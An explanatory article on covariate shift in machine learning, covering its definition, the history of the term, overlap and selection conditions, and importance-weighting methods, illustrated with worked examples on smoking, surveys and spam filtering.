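# Covariate shift: the assumption that class probabilities stay fixed while the inputs change, and when it fails

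## Two data distributions, and where the term covariate shift comes from

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a predictive model's inputs between training and use, while the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. In the opening chapter of Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), the machine-learning researcher Amos Storkey gives the example of a model that estimates a person's chance of having lung cancer in five years from their recent smoking habits. After a public smoking ban, many people smoke less, so the model is applied to a population with a different mix of habits from the one in its training data. Storkey argues that its estimate for any given smoking habits can stay the same, because someone who smokes as much as before has the same risk as before.

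Storkey says in a footnote that he ignores passive smoking and confounders, which are outside factors that influence both smoking and cancer. Passive smoking matters because it means a smoking ban can change the chance of cancer for people with the same recorded habits, which covariate shift assumes stays fixed. A ban clears smoke out of bars, so a waiter who has never smoked probably has a lower chance of cancer afterwards, even though their recorded habits are the same.

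### Features, labels and expected error

In this example, the smoking habits are the features, written x, which statisticians call covariates. The outcome the model has to predict, cancer or no cancer, is the label, written y. A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of features and label, such as the probability that a person drawn at random both smokes and develops cancer. The problem involves two joint distributions. The training distribution p produces the labelled examples, and the target distribution q produces the cases the model is used on.

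Features rarely determine the label, since two people with identical habits can have different outcomes. Each value of the features x therefore has a probability for each label y, written p(y|x) and called the posterior. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses this set-up because it allows for mislabelled data and unrecorded causes. Much of the earlier theory assumed a fixed function from features to label, which is the special case where the posterior gives one label probability 1 for each x.

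Suppose that 30% of people smoke before the ban and 20% after it, and that in both periods 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers develop cancer.

| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers in the population | 30% | 20% |
| Cancer among smokers | 10% | 10% |
| Cancer among non-smokers | 1% | 1% |
| Cancer in the whole population | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Smokers among people with cancer | 81% | 71% |
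| Smokers among people without cancer | 28% | 19% |

To judge a predictor f one needs a loss, a number L(y, f(x)) that states how bad it is to predict f(x) when the truth is y. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, use the common choice for classification: 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The average loss over the whole distribution is the expected error, which statisticians call the risk:

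R(f) = Σ L(y, f(x)) · p(x, y), summed over all combinations of x and y.

With the 0-or-1 loss, this is the probability of a mistake. Suppose a crude screening rule predicts cancer for every smoker and for nobody else. It is wrong for 90% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers. Its expected error is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 27.7%, before the ban and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 18.8%, after it. A clinic would want a loss that counts a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm, but the calculation would work the same way. The rule and each group's chance of cancer stay the same, but the error rate falls by about a third because there are fewer smokers, the group on which the rule does badly. An error rate from one population therefore need not hold in another, even in the mildest kind of shift.

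### Two ways to split a joint distribution

Any joint distribution factors in two ways, which *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks what students know, sets side by side:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y).

In the left-hand split, we draw a person's habits first and then the outcome given those habits, while in the right-hand split, we draw the outcome first and then the features given that outcome. Both splits describe a single population equally correctly. The choice between them matters when the population changes, because each suggests a different part that might stay fixed while the other changes.

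The table shows that on the first split the ban changed the share of smokers, p(x), but not the posterior, p(y|x). On the second split both parts changed. The overall cancer rate, p(y), fell from 3.7% to 2.8%, and the share of smokers fell both among people with cancer and among people without it. Anyone who described the ban only in terms of p(y) and p(x|y) would miss that the posterior stayed the same.

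Infectious disease tends to work the other way round. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives an example in which prevention makes an infection rarer while the clinical picture of those who have it stays the same. Here p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays fixed. The posterior p(y|x) also changes, because a cough is weaker evidence of an infection when fewer people have it.

The two cases differ in whether the features cause the label, as smoking causes cancer, or the label causes the features, as infection causes the cough. Moreno-Torres and colleagues build their definitions on this distinction, using credit card fraud as their example of features that determine the label and medical diagnosis as their example of the reverse. The direction is not always clear. They reason that a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, but one could equally argue that the theft of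 a card causes the unusual purchases.

Storkey warns that a model that estimates p(y|x) directly can do well in a stable environment whether x causes y or y causes x, because the posterior exists in either case and can be estimated from data. Its success there is not evidence that the posterior will stay the same when the environment changes. A developer who tests a diagnostic model on new patients from the same hospital in the same season learns how well the model fits that population, but not which factor will stay fixed when the population changes.

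Three terms follow from the two splits.

- Covariate shift means that q(x) differs from p(x) while q(y|x) equals p(y|x).
- Label shift, which Storkey and Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, means that q(y) differs from p(y) while q(x|y) equals p(x|y).
- Conditional shift means that q(y|x) differs from p(y|x).

The definitions in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, agree with these, and it lists "concept shift" and "concept drift" as other names for conditional shift. The terms can overlap. The infection example is a label shift and also a conditional shift, because the posterior changes. Several papers, including *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, use "concept drift" or "concept shift" only when p(x) stays the same. That narrower sense leaves no name for a population in which the inputs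 and the posterior both change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered such cases but set them aside, saying that they were rarer than the others, for which they gave no count, and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve".

### From survey samples to a name

Statisticians knew about this problem long before it was called covariate shift. Survey researchers use a sample to learn about a population, but some people are easier to reach than others. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note that students at the researcher's own university are easier to survey than prisoners.

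In economics, the standard reference is Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1979), which had circulated as a draft since 1977. Its application is women's labour supply. Wages are recorded only for women who have jobs, and those women are not a random sample of all women. Heckman treated the resulting bias as a missing variable. A regression on the selected sample omits the average effect, among the people in that sample, of all the unrecorded factors that affect the outcome. Heckman estimated this term from a separate model of who enters the sample and added it to the regression. The method is for samples in which selection is still related to the outcome after accounting for the features. Storkey notes that when it is not, the result is plain covariate shift.

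The term comes from the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, dealt with sample surveys and designed experiments, where the covariates in the observed data follow a different distribution from those in the whole population. This happens in surveys because some people are easier to reach, and in experiments because the experimenter picks the values to try. The work was some years old by 2000. The download on Kyoto University's *LSIC*, the page for Shimodaira's software, is dated 21 December 1997, but the page's text is later, so it does not show that the term is equally old.

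Shimodaira explained where the name came from in the closing chapter of the 2009 volume, where Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues gave some of the contributors space for personal comments. At a workshop at the Tokyo Institute of Technology the previous December, Shun-ichi Amari, a senior figure in the mathematics of learning, had asked after a talk why it was called covariate shift. Shimodaira replied from the audience that he had come up with the term for the title of his paper. He concluded that, since Amari had needed to ask, "my attempt for indicating the context was a failure". The context was regression, where statisticians call an explanatory variable a "covariate". People in machine learning would more naturally have said "input".

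In the same comment, Shimodaira wrote that weighting some observations more heavily than others was not a main contribution of the paper, although readers remember it for that remedy. The paper focused on a criterion for choosing how far to alter the weights and on extending the argument to Bayesian inference. He had since moved to other work, partly because he lacked a good application. He also described covariate shift as only a special form of selection bias, with a structure simple enough to allow a clear solution. Moreno-Torres and colleagues disagree in part. Selection can only remove members of a population, so a training set that contains inputs absent from the target population cannot be a selected sample of it, though the two can still differ by covariate shift.

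Machine learning researchers took up the term after 2000, and the 2009 volume collected their results. It grew out of "Learning When Test and Training Inputs Have Different Distributions", a workshop at the 2006 NIPS conference, one of the field's main meetings. The editors used "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distributions in training and in use, and kept "covariate shift" for the case where only the input distribution changes. Storkey's chapter lists six kinds of dataset shift, starting with covariate shift. The other five are prior probability shift, sample selection bias, deliberately rebalanced data, changes in measurement, and changes in the mix of sources behind the data. Most of the book's algorithms, however, are for covariate shift.

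The terminology was still unsettled in 2012, when Moreno-Torres and colleagues listed many names for dataset shift, from "changing environments" to "fracture points", and collected definitions of covariate shift that contradict each other. One paper from 2009 applied the term to a change in p(y|x), which most writers require to stay fixed. Another gave two definitions that are not equivalent. Shimodaira's own wording may have allowed this confusion. The sentence that Moreno-Torres and colleagues quote from the 2000 paper applies the term to any difference between the density of x in the observed data and its density where predictions will be evaluated. Neither that sentence nor the description on the LSIC page mentions p(y|x).

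The most widely read use of the phrase is in a 2015 paper by Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, which introduced batch normalization as a way to reduce "internal covariate shift". Batch normalization speeds up the training of deep neural networks. By "internal covariate shift" they meant that the inputs to each layer keep changing during training as the earlier layers change, which doesn't involve a second population. The batch normalization paper has about 60,000 citations and Shimodaira's 2000 paper about 2,500, according to a 2025 handout from his laboratory at Kyoto University, *統計学，機械学習，データサイエンスの手法と理論を探求*.

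Work on the safety of deployed systems mostly uses the older meaning. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night, when brightness and contrast are different. The inputs clearly change, but it is less obvious whether the posterior stays fixed, since that would require the same image to have the same probable content day and night. A nearly black frame suggests a covered lens or a tunnel at noon, but may well show an unlit road at midnight.

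## What the assumption says exactly

For a problem with a limited number of possible inputs, the covariate shift assumption is one equation, which has to hold for every label y:

q(y|x) = p(y|x) at every x where both p(x) > 0 and q(x) > 0.

The feature distributions p(x) and q(x) may differ in any way. With more than two labels, the equation must hold for the probability of each one. Suppose that patients with a certain scan have three possible diagnoses, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the training population and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 in the target population. The assumption is false because the second and third probabilities differ, even though the most probable diagnosis is the same in both populations.

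Many features, such as blood pressure, can take any value in a range. Each exact value then has probability zero, so a failure of the equation at a few isolated values does not change any overall probability. Mathematicians therefore require the equation to hold only for "almost every" x, which permits exceptions as long as their total probability is zero.

Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, gives a definition of this kind that covers both classification and regression, where the label is a number such as a price. Single prices have no useful probabilities, so Tasche works with sets of labels, such as all prices between €200,000 and €250,000. For each set, a single function of x must give the probability that the label falls in the set, for almost every x under both the training and target distributions. Since this applies to every set of labels, it fixes the whole distribution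 of the label at each x.

Some work on regression, such as Lee and Ma's (2025) *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, assumes only that the average label at each x is the same in both populations. Lee and Ma point out that this is weaker than the classical assumption. Suppose that flats with the same recorded features sell for €300,000 on average in two cities, but that prices stay within €10,000 of the average in one city and vary by up to €60,000 in the other. Lee and Ma's condition holds here, but the classical assumption fails. A seller who wants to know the average price can use a model from either city, but a bank that wants to know the chance of a sale below €250,000 will get a wrong answer if it uses a model from the other city. If the label is 1 for yes and 0 for no, its average is the probability of a yes, so the two assumptions are the same.

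### Inputs that never occur, and overlap

The equation leaves out inputs that occur in only one population because a posterior is a ratio:

p(y|x) = p(x, y) / p(x).

If an input never occurs in training, its training posterior is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, ask whether data on adults could help to train a system that diagnoses heart disease in infants. If age is one of the features, inputs for six-month-olds never occur in training, so they have no training posterior to compare with the target posterior. Any probability assigned to them is consistent with the training distribution. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* therefore concludes that an average difference between the two posteriors over the target's inputs is arbitrary if some of those inputs never occur in training.

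Two populations with no inputs in common satisfy the covariate shift assumption automatically, since there is no x at which the equation could fail. They also satisfy Tasche's version. If one population is adults and the other is infants, for example, the single function it requires can give the adult probabilities at adult ages and the infant probabilities at infant ages. The assumption is useless in this case because the adult probabilities place no constraint on the infant ones.

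Overlap is the separate condition that excludes such cases. Every input that is possible in the target must also have positive probability in training:

p(x) > 0 wherever q(x) > 0.

When features can take any value in a range, the condition applies to sets of inputs instead. Any set with probability zero in training must also have probability zero in the target, a property called absolute continuity. Tasche assumes it for combinations of features and labels and describes it as rather strong. Lee and Ma assume for the same purpose that the ratio q(x)/p(x) is finite everywhere.

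Overlap requires the training data to cover the target inputs, but not the reverse, so training data on adults and infants overlap with a target population of infants. Zennaro and Chen (2016), in *On the Use of Sparse Filtering for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, define covariate shift more strictly, requiring both populations to have the same set of possible inputs. They argue that one could not otherwise establish that the posteriors are equal. It seems clearer to keep overlap separate from equality of the posteriors, as Tasche does. Unlabelled target data give some evidence about overlap because it concerns only the inputs, while equality of the posteriors also concerns the labels. Without overlap, the training data do not determine the target posterior at some of the inputs the model will receive, even if the covariate shift assumption is true.

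### The whole posterior has to stay fixed

The covariate shift assumption can be false even when the best prediction is the same in both populations. For example, among messages with the same features, 60% might be spam in the training population and 90% in the target population. A spam filter that makes as few mistakes as possible marks all of these messages as spam in both populations, because spam is the more probable label. The assumption is still false, because the posterior has moved from 0.6 to 0.9.

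This change lowers the filter's error rate on these messages from 40% to 10%, so an estimate from the training population is badly off. The best decision stays the same if both kinds of mistake count equally, but it can change if they don't. If blocking a genuine message is three times as bad as letting spam through, the filter should block a message only when the probability of spam is above 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. It should then deliver these messages in the training population and block them in the target population. For any two different probabilities, some weighting of the mistakes puts the threshold between them. With two labels, equal posteriors therefore mean that the best decision is the same under every weighting, and vice versa.

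According to Kouw and Loog, the covariate shift assumption requires the posteriors to be equal over the whole feature space. They say people often take it to mean only that the decision boundary, where the best prediction switches from one label to the other, is in the same place in both populations. That condition is much easier to satisfy. For example, suppose cholesterol is the only feature, and the risk of heart disease rises smoothly with it and passes 0.5 at a single level. For the boundary to stay in place, the risk only has to be 0.5 at that level in both populations, lower below it and higher above it, whereas equal posteriors require the two risk curves to match at every level.

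Kouw and Loog suggest that the assumption "might be too restrictive to ever be valid in nature", but this is a conjecture, and they don't count how often it fails. They also mention experiments in which methods that rely on the assumption still worked when it was somewhat wrong, and they propose studying how a classifier behaves as the two posteriors become more different.

### Noisy labels and fixed labelling functions

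So far the labels have been noisy, so identical inputs can have different labels. If the labels are deterministic, with a fixed function f assigning each one, covariate shift means that the same f applies to both populations. The distinction between the boundary and the posterior then disappears, because the most probable label at x has probability 1. This may be one reason people confuse the two.

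The deterministic version is also much easier to refute. If a message is spam in the training data and an identical message is genuine in the target data, no single function can label both correctly. When labels are noisy, such a pair doesn't refute the assumption, because a message with a 0.6 probability of being spam can appear with both labels within one population. We would need many messages with the same or similar features to show that the share of spam among them has changed.

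Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, note that the lowest achievable error is zero if the label is a fixed function of the features and the model family contains that function. With noisy labels, some error remains however good the model is. Covariate shift leaves that remaining error unchanged at each x, though its average can change with the mix of inputs. For regression, Storkey, in the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, similarly divides the relation between x and y into a predictive function and a noise model. Both stay the same under covariate shift. The flats in the two cities share a predictive function but have different noise.

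### Selection by features alone

Covariate shift often arises because the training data are a selected part of the target population. Kouw and Loog give the example of a survey that asks whether a city is overpopulated. An interviewer on the main square mostly meets people who live in the centre, who tend to say yes, and meets too few of the people who live further out and would say no.

To see why selection by features alone preserves the posterior, let s = 1 mean that a member of the population enters the training data. The target distribution q describes the whole population, and the training distribution p describes the members with s = 1. Bayes' rule gives

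p(y|x) = q(y|x) · Pr(s = 1 | x, y) / Pr(s = 1 | x).

If the chance of entering the sample depends only on x, people with the same features are equally likely to take part whether they would say yes or no. The two selection probabilities in the formula are then equal, so their ratio is 1 and p(y|x) = q(y|x). Conversely, if the posteriors are equal, the ratio must be 1 for every label that occurs at x, so selection cannot depend on the label once the features are known. Matthias Hein sets out this equivalence in another chapter of the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues.

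The feature distribution does change. When selection does not depend on the label, a formula in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) implies that

p(x) = q(x) · Pr(s = 1 | x) / Pr(s = 1).

Suppose a city has 6,000 inhabitants in the centre and 4,000 in the outskirts. The interviewer reaches 15% of the people in the centre and 2.5% of those in the outskirts, whatever their opinion. A simple model predicts "yes" for everyone in the centre and "no" for everyone in the outskirts.

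| | Survey sample (training) | Whole city (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, yes | 810 | 5,400 |
| Centre, no | 90 | 600 |
| Outskirts, yes | 40 | 1,600 |
| Outskirts, no | 60 | 2,400 |
| Share of yes in the centre | 90% | 90% |
| Share of yes in the outskirts | 40% | 40% |
| Share of yes overall | 85% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the model | 87% | 78% |

The interviewer reaches 10% of the city overall. The centre's share is therefore multiplied by 15/10, rising from 60% of the city to 90% of the sample, while the outskirts' share is multiplied by 2.5/10, falling from 40% to 10%. The posterior and the model's accuracy within each district are the same in both columns. As with the smoking ban, the overall figures change only because the mix of groups changes.

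A change in the overall label frequency or the average accuracy is therefore no evidence against the covariate shift assumption. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, computes the target's label frequency by averaging the unchanged posterior over the target's inputs. In this example, that gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 70%. A pollster who knows how many people live in each district can recover this figure from the biased sample. A stable label frequency is no evidence for the assumption either. In a second city with the same population split, 80% of the centre and 55% of the outskirts might say yes. The overall share would again be 70%, even though both posteriors differ from those in the first city.

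In research on missing data, selection by features alone is called "missing at random". *Semi-supervised inference using unlabeled summary statistics* (2024) combines it with the requirement that almost every input has a positive chance of selection, which ensures overlap. Selection by itself guarantees only the reverse, that every input in the sample also occurs in the population, as *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) notes. The 2024 paper adds that "missing at random" essentially requires researchers to measure every factor that influences both the label and the selection.

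Credit scoring shows how hard it can be to meet both conditions at once. Lee and Ma mention models that lenders train on approved customers and use on rejected applicants. If a lender approves loans by a fixed rule based on the recorded features, selection depends on x alone and the posteriors agree wherever both exist. But applicants below the cut-off have no chance of entering the data, so overlap fails. If loan officers make exceptions after good but unrecorded interviews, some applicants below the cut-off enter the data, but they are probably better risks than others with the same recorded features, so the posteriors no longer agree.

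Some covariate shifts cannot come from selection, even when both populations have the same possible inputs. Hein shows that selection puts an upper limit on the ratio of the training distribution to the target distribution, because no one's chance of selection can exceed 1. Two bell curves with the same width but different centres break this rule, since their ratio grows without limit in one tail. If the posterior is the same under both curves, the change from one to the other is a covariate shift that selection could not have produced.

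Selection that depends on the label changes the posterior but can leave the best prediction unchanged. Suppose a company collected its training messages behind an old spam filter that had already deleted five out of every six spam messages, and the new filter will replace the old one. Out of 100 incoming messages with certain features, 90 are spam and 10 are genuine. The training data keep 15 of the spam messages and all 10 genuine ones, so the posterior probability of spam is 0.9 in the target but 0.6 in training, and spam is the more likely class in both.

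Hein works out when such selection leaves the most probable label unchanged. Selection multiplies the target's odds of spam by the ratio of the two chances of entering the data. Here the odds are 9 to 1 and the ratio is 1/6, which gives 1.5 to 1, so spam is still the more probable label. Where the label is nearly certain, the ratio can be far from 1 without changing the best prediction. It has to be exactly 1 only at the decision boundary. The covariate shift assumption requires a ratio of 1 at every input where both labels occur.

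### Relative to a set of features

Whether the assumption holds depends on the model's features as well as on the two populations. In the survey, the sample and the city satisfy it when the district is the feature. If the interviewer had not recorded the district, the model would have no features, and the only posterior would be the overall share of yes. That share is 85% in the sample and 70% in the city, so the assumption would fail. Tasche therefore defines covariate shift relative to a stated set of features and proves that the assumption can stop holding when a model drops or compresses some of them. Anyone who claims that two hospitals differ only by covariate shift has to say which patient features they mean.

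## Reweighting the training data, and when it helps

A pollster who has met too few people from the outskirts can correct the poll by counting each of their answers more than once. The usual remedy for covariate shift works the same way. Each training example gets an importance weight,

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

which is above 1 if its features are more common in the target population than in training, and below 1 if they are less common. In the survey from the previous section, each answer from the centre has a weight of 0.6/0.9, or 2/3, and each answer from the outskirts has a weight of 0.4/0.1, or 4.

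The simple model in that example was right about 810 people in the centre and 60 in the outskirts. With the weights, these count as 540 and 240, or 780 out of 1,000. This weighted accuracy of 78% equals the model's accuracy in the whole city, although the pollster has no answers from anyone outside the sample.

### Why the weights give the target error

The expected error of a predictor f on the target population is

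R_q(f) = Σ L(y, f(x)) · q(x) · q(y|x), summed over all x and y.

The covariate shift assumption lets us replace the target posterior with the training posterior:

R_q(f) = Σ L(y, f(x)) · q(x) · p(y|x).

Next we multiply and divide by p(x), which requires overlap:

R_q(f) = Σ L(y, f(x)) · [q(x)/p(x)] · p(x) · p(y|x).

The last two factors are the training distribution p(x, y). The target error is therefore an average over the training distribution, with each loss multiplied by its weight:

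R_q(f) = E_p[w(x) · L(y, f(x))].

Arthur Gretton and co-authors, in a chapter of the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, start from the more general weight q(x, y)/p(x, y), which is w(x) multiplied by q(y|x)/p(y|x). Under covariate shift, class probabilities stay fixed, so the second factor is 1 and the weight reduces to w(x). Otherwise, estimating that factor requires labels from the target population.

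The identity holds for any loss and any predictor chosen before looking at the examples. One can use it to estimate how well a finished model will do on the target, as the pollster did, or to train a model by searching for the f with the lowest weighted loss on the training examples.

### A line fitted to a curve

Suppose the true relation is y = x², without noise, and we fit y = bx, a straight line through the origin. The model is misspecified because no value of b gives the true curve. The feature x takes only three values, and large values are rare in the training data but common in the target data.

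| x | True y | Training probability | Target probability | Weight | Unweighted line | Weighted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1/6 | 2.11 | 2.79 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 4.22 | 5.58 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 | 6.33 | 8.37 |

The slope with the smallest average squared error is the average of xy divided by the average of x². Under the training probabilities, the slope is 5.7/2.7, or about 2.11. Weighting each example turns both averages into target averages, and the slope becomes 18.7/6.7, or about 2.79.

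On the target population, the average squared error is 4.40 for the unweighted line and 1.31 for the weighted line. On the training population, the unweighted line does better, with an error of 1.47 compared with 2.71. A straight line can't fit exactly at every x, so weighting makes the line much more accurate at x = 3, where most of the target cases are, and less accurate at x = 1 and x = 2.

With the model y = bx², both methods would give b = 1, with zero error in both populations.

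### What Shimodaira found

The two versions of the example correspond to the two main results of *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Shimodaira worked with models that give a probability p_θ(y|x) for each label, where θ stands for the model's parameters. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit such a model, picks the θ under which the observed labels are most probable. Shimodaira's version weights each example's contribution, maximising

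Σ w(x_i) · log p_θ(y_i|x_i), summed over the training examples.

If the model is misspecified, the full ratio q(x)/p(x) is the best weight for large samples, as measured by expected log loss on the target population. As the sample grows, the weighted average of the log-probabilities approaches its expected value on the target population, so the fitted θ approaches the best one in the model family for that population. Other weights generally lead to a different θ, and more data won't correct that. Survey statisticians already used a similar method, weighting each respondent by the inverse of their probability of being selected.

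If the model is correct, the best choice for large samples is no weighting at all. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) explains why. At each x, the true posterior has the lowest expected log loss of any posterior, so a θ that produces it is best at every x, however much weight each x receives. Weighting therefore doesn't change the answer that the fit approaches as the sample grows, but it does make the fit less precise.

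For example, suppose the truth is y = 2x plus noise with variance σ², and the training data contain 60, 30 and 10 examples at the three values of x. Both methods give a slope of 2 on average. The variance of the slope is σ²/270 without weights and about σ²/134 with them. Weighting doubles the variance because it puts 60% of the total weight on the 10 examples at x = 3.

A common summary of this loss is the effective sample size,

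(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

When the weights add up to the number of examples n, this equals n²/Σ w_i², the form that Gretton and co-authors derive. Here the 100 weights add up to 100 and their squares to about 392, which gives 10,000/392, or about 26. A weighted average of these 100 labels is therefore as noisy as a plain average of 26. The loss is smaller for the slope, a factor of two instead of four, because the heavily weighted examples at x = 3 also provide the most information about the slope. The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it can warn of a loss but doesn't give the exact loss for a particular model.

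### Weights between none and full

In practice a model is usually somewhat wrong and the sample is limited. For this case, Shimodaira proposed raising the weights to a power λ between 0 and 1. A λ of 0 makes all weights equal to 1, and a λ of 1 gives the full ratio. In the example of the line and the curve, λ = 0.5 changes the weights from 1/6, 1 and 6 to about 0.41, 1 and 2.45. The slope is then 2.54 and the target error is 1.74, which is most of the improvement from 4.40 with equal weights to 1.31 with the full ratio. The effective sample size is 62, compared with 26 for the full ratio.

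Shimodaira chose the λ that minimizes an information criterion, a score that estimates the target loss from the training data. The score extends Akaike's information criterion, which statisticians use to compare models of different complexity. It adds the fitted model's loss on the training examples, weighted by the full ratio, to a penalty for the instability of the fit. As λ rises, the loss term falls and the penalty grows. The calculation requires the ratio q(x)/p(x) or a reasonable estimate of it.

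Takafumi Kanamori and Shimodaira work through an example in the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. The true relationship is a cubic curve, y = −x + x³ plus noise, and the model is a straight line. The training inputs centre on 0.5, while the target inputs centre on 0 and are less spread out. With 100 training examples, the fully weighted line was very close to the line fitted to 100 fresh target examples, while the unweighted line was far off. The criterion gave λ = 0.56. In another simulation, in which the experimenter also picked the training inputs, they varied how wrong the model was. The chosen λ was close to 0 when the model was nearly right and approached 1 as the misfit grew.

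Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a linear model at several values of λ instead of choosing one, then average the predictions with shares calculated from the data. They prove that for large samples this does as well as the best possible mixture when the model is wrong. When the model is right, nearly all of the share goes to fits close to the unweighted one. The user doesn't need to know beforehand which case applies. In their simulations, the average often, but not always, predicted better than methods that select one λ.

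### Where the weights come from

Except in designed experiments and some surveys, the ratio q(x)/p(x) is unknown, and the analyst has to estimate it from the training inputs and a set of unlabelled target inputs. The obvious way is to estimate the two feature distributions separately and divide one by the other. According to *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, this tends to work poorly because estimating a density is hard. Division makes the errors worse. If the true p(x) at some input is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.05, the weight there is twice what it should be. Three other methods estimate the ratio directly.

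A **classifier** can estimate the weights if it is trained on a mix of equal numbers of training and target inputs to tell which set each input came from. If c(x) is the probability that an input x comes from the target, then c(x)/(1 − c(x)) equals q(x)/p(x). In the example above, 6 out of 7 inputs with x = 3 in the mix would come from the target, so the odds are 6 to 1 and the weight is 6. The method needs accurate probabilities from the classifier, not just accurate guesses about which set an input came from.

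**Kernel mean matching** chooses weights that make the training inputs resemble the target inputs on average. With only three possible inputs, the weights must average 1, and the weighted averages of x and x² must equal their target values of 2.5 and 6.7. These three conditions determine the three weights, which are 1/6, 1 and 6. For richer inputs, the method uses a kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs, in place of a very large set of such averages. Gretton and co-authors also cap the weights so that no single example can dominate. In 100 repetitions of the cubic example, their estimated weights led to a lower error than either the true ratio or Shimodaira's criterion, so the true ratio is not always the best weight for a limited sample, even when it is known.

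**Direct ratio estimation** fits a function r(x) to the ratio w(x) itself. With least squares, the fit minimises the training average of (r(x) − w(x))², which expands to the training average of r(x)², minus twice the training average of r(x)·w(x), plus a constant. By the weighting identity, the training average of r(x)·w(x) equals the target average of r(x). Both averages that involve r(x) can therefore be estimated from samples without knowing w(x).

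The theory behind these methods is less settled than their popularity suggests. In *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, Adil and Błasiok (2025) give what they describe as the first guarantees for weights from logistic regression, the most common choice of classifier. The guarantee applies when both feature distributions belong to the same exponential family, a class that includes bell curves. It requires a large number of examples, and halving the permitted error multiplies that number by 256. This is an upper limit, so fewer may be enough. They also point out that the standard analysis of kernel mean matching gives it no better guarantee than a naive method that learns the labels from the training data and averages the predictions over the target inputs, so that analysis doesn't explain why kernel mean matching works well in practice.

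Adil and Błasiok also defend dividing two estimated densities. They prove that it can work for estimating a target average if the ratio is moderate for most target inputs and one discards examples whose estimated ratio exceeds a limit. Their results require restrictions on the distributions, and some restriction is unavoidable. Shai Ben-David, another contributor to the 2009 volume, stresses that no finite sample gives a reliable estimate of the ratio if the two feature distributions are unrestricted. Many guarantees also assume that the ratio has an upper limit, which rules out cases like Hein's two bell curves. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) develops estimates for unbounded ratios.

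The problem gets harder as the number of features grows, because the ratio has to reflect every difference between the populations, even in features unrelated to the label. Suppose a model predicts heart disease from records that include the colour of the patient's file. If the target hospital uses more blue files, patients with blue files in the training data get larger weights. These weights are correct, but they make the fit less stable without improving it.

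Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, deal with this by first learning a short summary of the features that keeps what predicts the label. They then estimate the ratio for the summary and fit a weighted model to it. For a moderately smooth relation, halving their error bound takes 2¹⁰² times as much data with 100 features, but only 2⁷, or 128, times as much with a five-number summary. Across six datasets, using the summary and the weighting together gave the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared. The gain depends on the summary keeping all the information about the label, since otherwise the class probabilities given the summary may differ between the populations.

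### Cross-validation needs weights too

Weights also matter for choosing between models. The standard method is cross-validation, which splits the training data into parts, fits the model on all but one, measures the error on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. The parts left out come from the training distribution, so the result estimates the error on that distribution. In the example of the line and the curve, cross-validation with plenty of data would select the slope of 2.11 over the slope of 2.79, although the slope of 2.11 has more than three times the target error.

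Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply each loss on the left-out data by w(x). They prove that when one example is left out at a time, the expected result is exactly the target error of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The proof applies the same weighting identity to the left-out example and uses the fixed posterior at the same step. The result holds for any loss, model and fitting method, whereas Shimodaira's criterion is for models fitted by weighted likelihood.

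In a simulation, Sugiyama and his co-authors fitted a straight line to 150 noisy points from a wavy curve. The training inputs centred on 1 and the target inputs on 2, where training examples were scarce. They chose λ by ordinary and by weighted cross-validation, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The average target error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with weighted. Choosing the best λ each time using the test data would have given 0.069. These runs used the true density ratio. When they instead estimated the densities, using 100 unlabelled target inputs, the errors were only slightly larger, but this problem has a single feature, which makes the estimation easy.

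### The dispute of 2009

If a correct model needs no weights, a more flexible model could replace weighting. Several contributors to the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues disagreed about this approach.

Storkey argued that the benefit of weighting is "a computational benefit rather than a fundamental modeling benefit". When we fit a weighted line to a curve, we fit the region where the target inputs are and stop trying to explain most of the training data. A model made of several local lines would fit that region just as well without weights, and it would also fit the rest of the curve. Weighting saves us the computation of fitting regions where we don't need predictions.

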